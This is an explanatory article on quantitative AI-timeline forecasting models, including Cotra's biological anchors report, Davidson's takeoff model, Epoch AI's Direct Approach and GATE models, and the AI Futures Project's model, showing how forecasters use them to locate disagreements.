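# Shared quantitative models in disputes over AI timelines

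## What it means to share a forecasting model

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or influence. Much of the literature concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts for this and similar milestones range from next year to the next century. Since 2020, several research groups have published quantitative models that other people can run with their own numbers. These include a notebook built on comparisons with the human brain and, more recently, web-based models revised every few months. People who disagree about dates can run the same model and ask which of their numbers the disagreement comes from.

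A conversation from November 2023 shows the problem. Habryka, who helps run the web forum LessWrong, invited three forecasters to a written discussion: Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. The question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. (A median is the date that a forecaster thinks the event is as likely to precede as to follow.)

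Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were 36 years apart, and neither could tell why from the dates alone. A late date can come from a high estimate of the computing power AI needs, an expectation that investment will dry up, or a general suspicion that something will go wrong. Kokotajlo admitted at the outset that he did not understand Erdil's views well.

Kokotajlo had less trouble locating his disagreement with Cotra, because they both used the same kind of model, in which AI arrives once developers can afford enough computation to train it. His estimate of the required computation was a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower than hers. He said this was because he put less faith in comparisons with the brain and thought AI could learn mostly from short tasks, with a little training on long ones. Cotra replied that she now agreed with both points, but that other considerations kept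 her estimate higher, such as how poorly language models learned new skills from a few examples. Habryka judged that the differences they identified explained some but not most of the gap.

A shared model helps two forecasters find out which of their assumptions lead them to different dates. They first settle on one milestone, which can remove a surprising amount of disagreement by itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Each forecaster then replaces the model's default numbers with their own, and they compare the resulting dates. Next, they copy each other's numbers across one at a time to see which ones change the date. A number that changes it a lot may be a crux, meaning that agreement on it would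 bring their conclusions closer together. They can ignore a number that barely affects the date, even if they disagree strongly about it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works, defends the practice by arguing that forecasters already weigh many considerations to reach their views, and that a model lets others see the weighing. The group concedes that only some of its numbers rest on data. The rest are intuitive guesses, which it invites readers to change.

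### The simplest compute model

Forecasters measure the size of an AI training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, forecasters also calculate effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

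An explainer from Epoch AI on Cotra's 2020 report divides the question "when?" into how much computation transformative AI needs and when a developer will be able to afford it. In its barest form, that gives one equation:

years to go = (log₁₀ of required effective compute − log₁₀ of current effective compute) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose the largest run today stands at 10²⁷ effective FLOP, transformative AI needs 10³², and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The distance is 32 − 27 = 5 orders of magnitude, so the answer is five years. Someone who accepts the other two numbers but thinks the requirement is 10³⁶ gets nine years, and the four-year gap belongs entirely to that one entry. (When several entries differ at once, dividing the gap among them takes a calculation of its own.)

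Because the equation works in logarithms, a very large disagreement about what AI needs can produce only a modest disagreement about dates. If growth is one order of magnitude a year, a thousandfold difference in the requirement moves the date by three years. At a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, it moves the date by twelve, so the dispute matters far more to people who expect slow growth.

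Effective compute is the money spent on a training run, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the algorithmic gain, so its growth rate in logarithms is the sum of the growth rates of those three parts. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, put the historical rate of algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, based on work on computer vision. It modeled spending as growing by 146% to 246% a year, or another 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude. Two forecasters who agree on the total may therefore disagree about every part of it, and a model that takes only the total as an input won't show that disagreement.

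### From single numbers to a distribution of dates

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so most models take a range for each. The output is then a probability distribution over dates, which gives the chance of arrival by each year. It is usually computed by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times.

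Suppose the requirement in the example could instead lie anywhere from 10²⁹ to 10³⁵, and growth anywhere from half to one and a half orders of magnitude a year, with every exponent and growth rate in those ranges equally likely. The median is still five years, but one run in ten finishes within about two and a half years and one in ten takes more than nine. The spread is lopsided because dividing by a low growth rate adds more time than dividing by a high one removes. This arithmetic is part of the reason timeline forecasts commonly have long tails towards late dates.

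Epoch AI's model estimated the probability of transformative AI from repeated simulations. Each run drew a compute requirement, then for each year multiplied the algorithmic gain, the investment and the FLOP per dollar, and checked whether the product exceeded that requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of runs that had exceeded their requirement by then. With the default inputs, this was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. The remaining runs did not exceed their requirement this century because the model capped both algorithmic gains and the share of world output that anyone would spend on a training run. Epoch AI warned readers not to treat these figures as its authors' overall view.

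Two people could use the same model with the same inputs and still make different forecasts, because people adjust a model's output. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran its model with his own inputs and got a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He then moved his actual forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

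Comparing medians can also miss most of a disagreement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) published their forecasts for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029, only fourteen months later. Both gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030 and Halstead by January 2050. They disagree mainly about how long it could take if progress is slow.

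### Inputs and structure

An input, or parameter, is a number that the model takes as given and a user can change. Structure is everything else, namely the equations and the choice of variables in them. In the simplest compute model, the inputs are the required compute, the current level and the growth rate. The structure includes the assumptions that growth stays constant and that compute is the only requirement.

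The same topic can involve both inputs that users can change and assumptions built into the equations. The *Direct Approach* model let users set the largest share of world output that could be spent on a training run (the default range was 0.0137% to 1.46%), but the equations always included a ceiling. Similarly, someone who expects growth to rise as AI speeds up AI research can enter a higher growth rate and get an earlier date. But that number stands in for a missing equation, so an opponent who disputes it as a measurement of past growth will not be addressing the claim that AI will speed up research.

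Model builders distinguish a model's structure from its inputs. When Cotra asked for comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, she explained that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the framework and that many inputs were still in flux. The two are harder to separate when a forecast goes wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive set of inputs had implied a less than 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They considered whether the parameters or the modelling were at fault, but reached no strong conclusion.

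### The forms a shared model takes

How much an outsider can do with a model depends on how its authors publish it. A spreadsheet or notebook holds formulas and numbers in one file, so a user can alter either. Cotra's 2020 report came with a notebook that plotted the user's own probability curve beside hers and those of two other forecasters. But the user has to find the right cells and understand what they contain.

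A web playground is easier to use. The user moves sliders or fills in boxes, and the graphs change. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced Epoch AI's playground for a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy in which AI speeds up its own development. Besides the input boxes, the site has a summary of 10,000 Monte Carlo samples and a report on which parameters matter most. A companion page, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has a diagram with parts that readers can click to see the underlying mathematics. Visitors cannot rewrite the equations from the page. Playgrounds also need upkeep. Epoch AI turned off the interactive part of its *Direct Approach* page when it redesigned its website in March 2024, but left the code public.

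Open code gives the most freedom to people who can program. In *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the GitHub user uvafan published the programs behind the forecasts for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025. Readers can change the values in a parameter file and rerun the forecast, or edit the program itself. A separate folder holds a version from May 2025, so they can also compare the two.

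AI 2027 also had written supplements, which set out the reasoning behind its forecasts. Readers can't adjust prose as they can a slider, but it can show a critic why the authors chose a number, and a slider alone explains little of that. Written specifications also reveal mistakes. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for yearly spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%. The appendix to the same page still lists a distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3, which reproduces the old range, a mismatch that a reader could not have noticed from the graphs alone.

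### Two conditions for success

Two parties can use a shared model to explain their disagreement only if they both accept its equations and can argue about each input without reopening the others.

Erdil's position in 2023 did not meet the requirement about equations. He told Cotra and Kokotajlo that he would more or less agree with Cotra's distribution if he fully accepted the kind of compute-based model they used. But he gave such a model only a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered, and he expected a much longer wait if it did not. Differences in inputs would have accounted for almost none of the 27 years between his median and Cotra's.

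Three years later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil attributed the difference mainly to the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computers. He put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and put Kokotajlo's estimate at over 50%. A model can't use either estimate as an input unless its equations include that loop.

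Inputs to a forecasting model are hard to argue about separately because beliefs about one are often tied to beliefs about another. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, relies on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo had assumed that each doubling of the horizon would come more easily than the last. In December 2025, he switched to a steady exponential trend and kept his other inputs fixed, which moved his date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. He then doubted whether he should have kept them fixed, because the steady trend went with a different reading of what a time horizon measures, and on that reading he was no longer sure how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

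## The biological anchors spreadsheet

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Her median was about 2050, a date she abandoned in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that most of her assumptions had held up but that the date was about twenty years too late.

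Strictly, Cotra's milestone was not the arrival of transformative AI. It was the year in which someone could pay for the final training run of a single "transformative model", whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. She needed four quantities: the FLOP such a run would take with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that number, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the dollars a developer would spend on one run. The probability that the run is affordable in a given year is the probability that

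(FLOP needed with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020) ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

This is the simplest compute model, except that better algorithms lower the compute requirement instead of raising effective compute.

### Estimating the size of the training run

Most of the report concerns the FLOP needed with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked for comparable amounts of computation in nature, which she called biological anchors. The three anchors she relied on most start from the human brain, which she took to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guessed that the AI designs of 2020 were about ten times less efficient, so that a transformative model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is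 three or four words.)

From this running cost she estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Neural networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and a model working at human speed would process perhaps 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The formula for the whole training run is then

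training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and the bracket is the number of training examples the model needs. K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier neural networks. Her median for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length. It measures how many subjective seconds the model must run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word of a text, but it could be years for scientific research.

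H multiplies the requirement because a longer horizon makes every example longer without reducing the number of examples. Cotra illustrated this with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, a size between a bee and a mouse. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples of 3,600 seconds each, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which would cost $200 million at the price she assumed for 2020. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs, but the printed answer matches 3 × 10⁹.) If one second of play were enough to judge a change, the cost would fall 3,600-fold, to about $56,000.

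### The dispute over horizon length

Cotra thought that any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for long horizons started from the fact that AI systems learn slowly. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading, yet GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and developers might have to train it directly for that ability. Animals' ability to learn came from natural selection, which took roughly a generation to distinguish a better learner from a worse one. If AI training works similarly, one example could take months or years.

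She also gave reasons for expecting shorter horizons. People can often break a long task into short steps, and human feedback can reward an action immediately if the person judging it knows what tends to work out well. OpenAI's system for the game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty.

Most training would mix short and long tasks, so the effective horizon is an average that depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's spreadsheets, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. If the fraction is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, and the training run needs about 150,000 times as much computation. Cotra observed that different intuitions about the effective horizon seemed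 to be an important source of disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary from 2021, that the technical reviewers also found it the most contentious part of the analysis.

### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. Three more anchors came from other biological quantities. For each of the six, she also assumed a rate at which algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement and a limit on the total reduction by 2100.

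| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Limit on algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain-like running cost, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
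| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Summaries of the report differ a little on the medians. Epoch AI's explainer, for instance, gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one.

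The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised this to 10²⁷ because human designs usually fall short of nature's. She then raised it to 10²⁸ because the lower figure implied a substantial chance that existing systems would already have been transformative.

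The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. Under this anchor, developers would have to repeat natural selection's entire search, without finding a more efficient one.

The genome anchor is based on the intuition that evolution searched over compact genomes, not finished brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model needs far fewer parameters and examples, although each example lasts between 1 and 32 years. Cotra was sceptical. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same reasoning a model that learns new video games should have cost less than $3 million to train, but nobody had managed to build one.

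Cotra combined the anchors by weighting each by her probability that it was the right one. She gave 65% in total to the three anchors based on brain-sized networks, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. Alexander pointed out that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast from the medium-horizon anchor alone would be nearly the same.

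### Algorithms, prices and spending

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the computation needed to reach a benchmark such as AlexNet's score, but could not yet do so for a transformative model. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component, and her estimate of it later proved to be her most consequential error.

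She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that this number would double every 2.5 years until it approached 10²⁴. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year. She based the 1% on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, from which she estimated that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Transformative AI would be worth more, so she allowed 1% a year for five years. She also assumed that a whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of one year's GDP for that run.

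### Following one anchor to a date

In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor required 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020, and that requirement has halved two and a half times since, to about 5 × 10³³. That leaves a gap of 7.1 orders of magnitude. Each year, cheaper hardware closes 0.12 of an order of magnitude, higher spending closes 0.15 and better algorithms close another 0.15. At a combined 0.42 a year, the gap would close in 17 years, in 2042.

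Two limits delay this slightly. Algorithmic progress reaches its thousandfold limit in 2040, and spending reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2042, after which it grows only as fast as the economy. The run becomes affordable in late 2043, at a cost of about $420 billion. Cotra's spreadsheet slows each trend gradually as it nears its limit, so its dates are somewhat later than those from this straight-line arithmetic.

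The same calculation gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2035 for the short horizon, 2042 for the genome, 2063 for the long horizon and the late 2070s for evolution. The dates for the short- and long-horizon anchors are less than 30 years apart, even though the anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude in FLOP.

The limits can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a user thinks algorithms improve twice as fast as Cotra assumed, and changes the medium anchor's halving time from two years to one. In the straight-line version, the date doesn't move, because although algorithms reach their limit in 2030 instead of 2040, the developer still has to wait until 2043 for money and hardware to grow enough. If the user also raises the limit to five orders of magnitude, the date moves to 2036. Anyone who tested only the halving time would wrongly conclude that the speed of algorithmic progress didn't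 matter.

### What the model forecast

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8% probability that the training run would be affordable by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052. Karnofsky's summary has slightly different figures: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Transformative AI could arrive later or earlier than the date when a developer can first afford the training run. It could arrive later if the developer lacked suitable data or took years to make the system reliable, or if regulation stopped the work. It could arrive earlier if someone found a cheaper route than training one enormous model. Cotra expected the delays to matter more in the near term and the cheaper routes to matter more later, so she thought the model's early probabilities were too high and its late ones too low. She guessed that these effects roughly cancelled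 at the median, and rounded it from 2052 to 2050.

### What users could change

Cotra published her model in two main parts. A Python notebook generated the probability distribution of required FLOP for each anchor, and a spreadsheet imported those distributions and turned them into dates. Users had to edit the notebook to change the assumptions about the brain's computing power or the scaling law. In the spreadsheet, they could change the price of computation and its halving time, the spending trend and its cap, and the growth rate of GDP. For each anchor, they could also set a weight, the time algorithmic gains took to halve the requirement, and a limit on those gains, or shift the requirement up or down by orders of magnitude. Cotra supplied a template and three completed versions, for her best guess and for aggressive and conservative assumptions.

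The spreadsheet used a probability distribution only for the required FLOP. It fixed the halving time of the price of computation at 2.5 years and the doubling time of spending at two years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that this made the model overconfident. He wanted core variables such as the price halving time and algorithmic efficiency to have distributions that could change over time.

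In the medium-horizon example, the training run becomes affordable in 2041 if the price of computation halves every two years, and in 2053 if it halves every four. Either rate would have been a reasonable guess in 2020, but the spreadsheet's probability curve did not reflect this uncertainty because the halving time was a fixed number.

Cotra did test other values, in aggressive and conservative versions with medians of 2040 and 2080, which she regarded as the edges of the plausible range. But these were separate curves, and they didn't widen the best-guess curve that most readers quoted. That curve put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median that Astral Codex Ten treated as current in 2026. Alexander thought a formal sensitivity analysis on proper distributions might have revealed how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

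Hobbhahn had adapted the model to reflect his disagreements and got earlier dates. He wrote that he had collected the disagreements first, without selecting for shorter timelines. In December 2023 he added a note saying that even his aggressive forecast had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and got a later median of about 2090.

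### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%. She warned that these estimates were likely to keep changing.

She thought the most important changes were to what the AI would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up progress and help build AI that automates everything else. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so the first transformative model could be smaller.

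Cotra also came to think that transformative AI might not have to learn new skills efficiently, though she had not seen much evidence that AI could learn as efficiently as people. That requirement had been her main reason for expecting long horizons, so she gave short ones more weight. She added an anchor for a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her original short-horizon anchor had been centred on 32 seconds.

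Cotra made a smaller change by correcting her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. In the medium-horizon example, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by about four years, half the effect of switching from the medium to the short horizon. She also gave some weight to the continued success of larger models and to benchmark results that had improved faster than forecasters expected.

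The spreadsheet had no input for one of Cotra's reasons. The 2020 model treated spending and algorithmic progress as trends that depended only on the year, but she now expected profitable AI products to attract more research funding, and AI systems to take over part of the research before any of them was transformative. Her colleague Tom Davidson was already working on a model that linked the abilities of AI to the speed of its development.

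## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Davidson released his Full Takeoff Model in January 2023. It keeps Cotra's compute requirement, but how fast spending grows and algorithms improve also depends on how much of the world's work AI can already do.

The milestone in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) is AI that can readily perform every cognitive task. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. He weights each task by its share of all earnings from work in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary changes to software and working practices would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year. Fully automating the task also requires enough computers to replace everyone who does it.

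Davidson was mainly interested in the length of takeoff, the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With his best-guess inputs, the model predicted full automation in about 2040, after a takeoff of roughly three and a half years. In simulations that drew each input from a range, the median date for full automation was 2043.

### The loop, step by step

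Davidson's central estimate was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, in line with Cotra's anchors. An AI that does only some of the tasks needs less. He expressed the difference as the effective FLOP gap:

effective FLOP gap = training FLOP to automate 100% of tasks ÷ training FLOP to automate 20% of tasks

His central value for the gap was four orders of magnitude, which puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, but he considered anything from one to nine orders possible. The largest training runs of 2022 were up to twelve orders of magnitude short of what full automation would require. AI seemed so far from doing 20% of tasks that he placed that point at least three orders away, which left a gap of at most nine. He considered a small gap plausible because human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, yet some people can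 do far more demanding work than others.

In Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks each time the largest training run passes a threshold, and the people who did those tasks move immediately to the ones that remain. When AI has automated 6% of tasks, investors realise how much it is worth, a moment Davidson called "wake-up", and investment in AI grows faster from then on.

AI also takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. The extra research raises the number of FLOP a dollar buys and how much each FLOP achieves. Effective compute then grows faster, so training runs pass the next threshold sooner.

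Growing by twelve orders of magnitude at a constant 0.42 a year, the rate in Cotra's medium-horizon example, would take until about 2050, ten years longer than in Davidson's best guess. AI speeding up its own development explains only part of the difference, because Davidson also expected spending to rise faster than Cotra did.

### Semi-endogenous growth

How strongly the loop accelerates depends on how research turns into progress. Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress comes from research but gets harder as the stock of ideas grows. In the notation of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on a later model of the same family, the relation for software is

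growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is the current efficiency of the algorithms and R is the amount of research. A positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If λ is below one, doubling the research less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The constant θ scales the formula to match measured growth.

If research grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/φ times that rate. If λ/φ is 1.25, for example, research has to grow by 20% a year to keep efficiency growing by 25% a year. If the amount of research stays constant, efficiency growth slows down.

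AI can change this because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so R doubles whenever S does, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−φ). Progress accelerates if λ/φ is above one and slows if it is below one. With λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, each doubling of efficiency takes about 5% less time than the one before. With φ at 0.5, each takes about 7% longer. The evidence doesn't settle whether the ratio is above or below one. In the documentation for GATE, Epoch AI reports that Davidson's estimates for software ran from about 0.8 to 5.

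Davidson roughly calculated how much research AI systems could do. If 20,000 people double software efficiency every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, a doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But if developers trained that AI with 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of that computing power could run about 100 million copies of it, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. The copies would do four million years of work in about two weeks.

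This assumes that 100 million researchers can usefully work side by side. Phil Trammell, in an article listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that progress may depend on how well people can divide such work and recombine the results, and that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for this. Davidson's model does include a penalty for crowding and an input for how much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest. Such bottlenecks can severely limit the wider economy too. In the model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed.

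### The Takeoff Speeds playground

Epoch AI's playground for the model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty others. The main inputs include the training requirement, the effective FLOP gap, the crowding penalty and the strength of research bottlenecks. Users can start from a best-guess, aggressive or conservative preset.

Epoch AI singles out one of the site's ready-made reports, a summary of 10,000 Monte Carlo samples, as a good overview of the scenarios most plausible under the model. Another report repeats the summary assuming lower compute requirements, and a third compares several scenarios side by side. There is also a report on the importance of each input, but Epoch AI calls the sensitivity analysis behind it "superficial".

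Changing one input at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Most single changes move the date without removing the sudden acceleration in hardware and software. One exception is setting the crowding input so that extra researchers add almost nothing. The conservative preset also removes the acceleration, even after a user restores the inputs for crowding and research bottlenecks to their usual values, so some combination of the other inputs must be responsible.

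### Why harder tasks made investors wake up earlier

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than they had thought, but doesn't change their mind about the easiest 20%. In the playground, they would raise the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. Wake-up then happens about two and a half years earlier, which is odd because the user has learned nothing that makes early automation easier.

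A critic traced the result to a few lines of code. The program has to know how much compute each share of tasks needs, but the user enters only the requirement for all tasks and the gap. It fills in the rest with a fixed rule:

FLOP for a share of tasks = FLOP for all tasks ÷ gap^(k/7)

The exponent k is 4 for half of the tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the first task. A wider gap therefore spreads out the thresholds below 20% as well as those above it, so if the 20% threshold stays fixed, the lower ones fall.

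The critic then edited the code so that the thresholds below 20% were fixed fractions of the 20% threshold. The table lists the requirements under both rules.

| Share of tasks | Best-guess inputs | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder, original code | Same inputs, edited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
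| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |

In the original code, the compute needed for wake-up, at 6% of tasks, falls about tenfold. In the edited version it doesn't change, and neither do the dates of the early milestones. Takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Both runs use the same inputs, so the early wake-up comes from the equations. Moving the two sliders differently wouldn't prevent it, because two numbers can't set the thresholds for 5%, 20% and 100% independently.

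The rule for filling in the thresholds also matters in the other direction. Someone might think that 20% automation needs 10³² FLOP and that an algorithmic trick would then deliver the rest almost immediately, so that the gap is close to one. With those values, the original code delays wake-up by three years and brings full automation forward by a little over one year. The edited code doesn't change wake-up and brings full automation forward by 3.4 years. The choice of rule therefore changes this person's date for full automation by more than two years, even though the rule isn't one of the inputs.

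Davidson defended the original rule on the reasonable ground that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. But he also wrote that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the code, the whole distance from the first task to 20% is only half the distance from 20% to 100%, so his best-guess settings don't match his stated view.

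### A slower takeoff and an earlier date

Davidson also concluded, surprisingly, that for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. In the model, a wider gap between the training requirements for partial and full automation lets partly capable AI arrive sooner and help with AI development for longer, which brings full automation forward. This follows from the equations as long as the user changes only the gap.

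However, a person's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff may affect other inputs. For example, someone who thinks organisations will struggle to fit AI into complicated work might widen the gap to 10⁷, make research bottlenecks more severe, and remove the option of training a model longer so that it needs less compute to run. With these settings, the unedited playground gives a slower takeoff and a later date. Davidson's rule therefore holds only if the causes of slow takeoffs are independent of the other causes of delay, and the model provides no evidence that they are.

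It is also hard to adapt the model to a world in which automation creates new jobs. Davidson suggested that users who expect many new tasks could strengthen the bottlenecks and include the new tasks in the training requirement. But the number of new tasks would depend on how long automation takes, which the model is supposed to forecast. The training requirement would no longer be a constant, so changing its value isn't enough.

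### GATE

John Crox re-ran Davidson's model in 2025. In March of that year, Epoch AI released a larger model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, and has 35 listed parameters, not counting the settings of its optional add-ons.

Its compute module models how society's spending on chips, hardware research and software research increases effective compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware benefits only new chips. The cost of adding chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion, and about 30% of the stock wears out each year. Software efficiency can reach at most 10,000 times its 2025 level, according to the documentation.

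The automation module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. About 10% of tasks are automated at the start, and that share stays constant until effective training compute passes a threshold. It then rises by the same amount with each further order of magnitude until AI can do every task, at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP by default. Developers can also make up for one order of magnitude less training compute by using about two orders of magnitude more compute to run the model.

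The growth module calculates world output from human workers, AI workers and physical capital. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and investment to maximise the lifetime wellbeing of an average household. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually automate every task. GATE's planner invests from the first year, while the investors in Davidson's model wait for 6% automation before they react.

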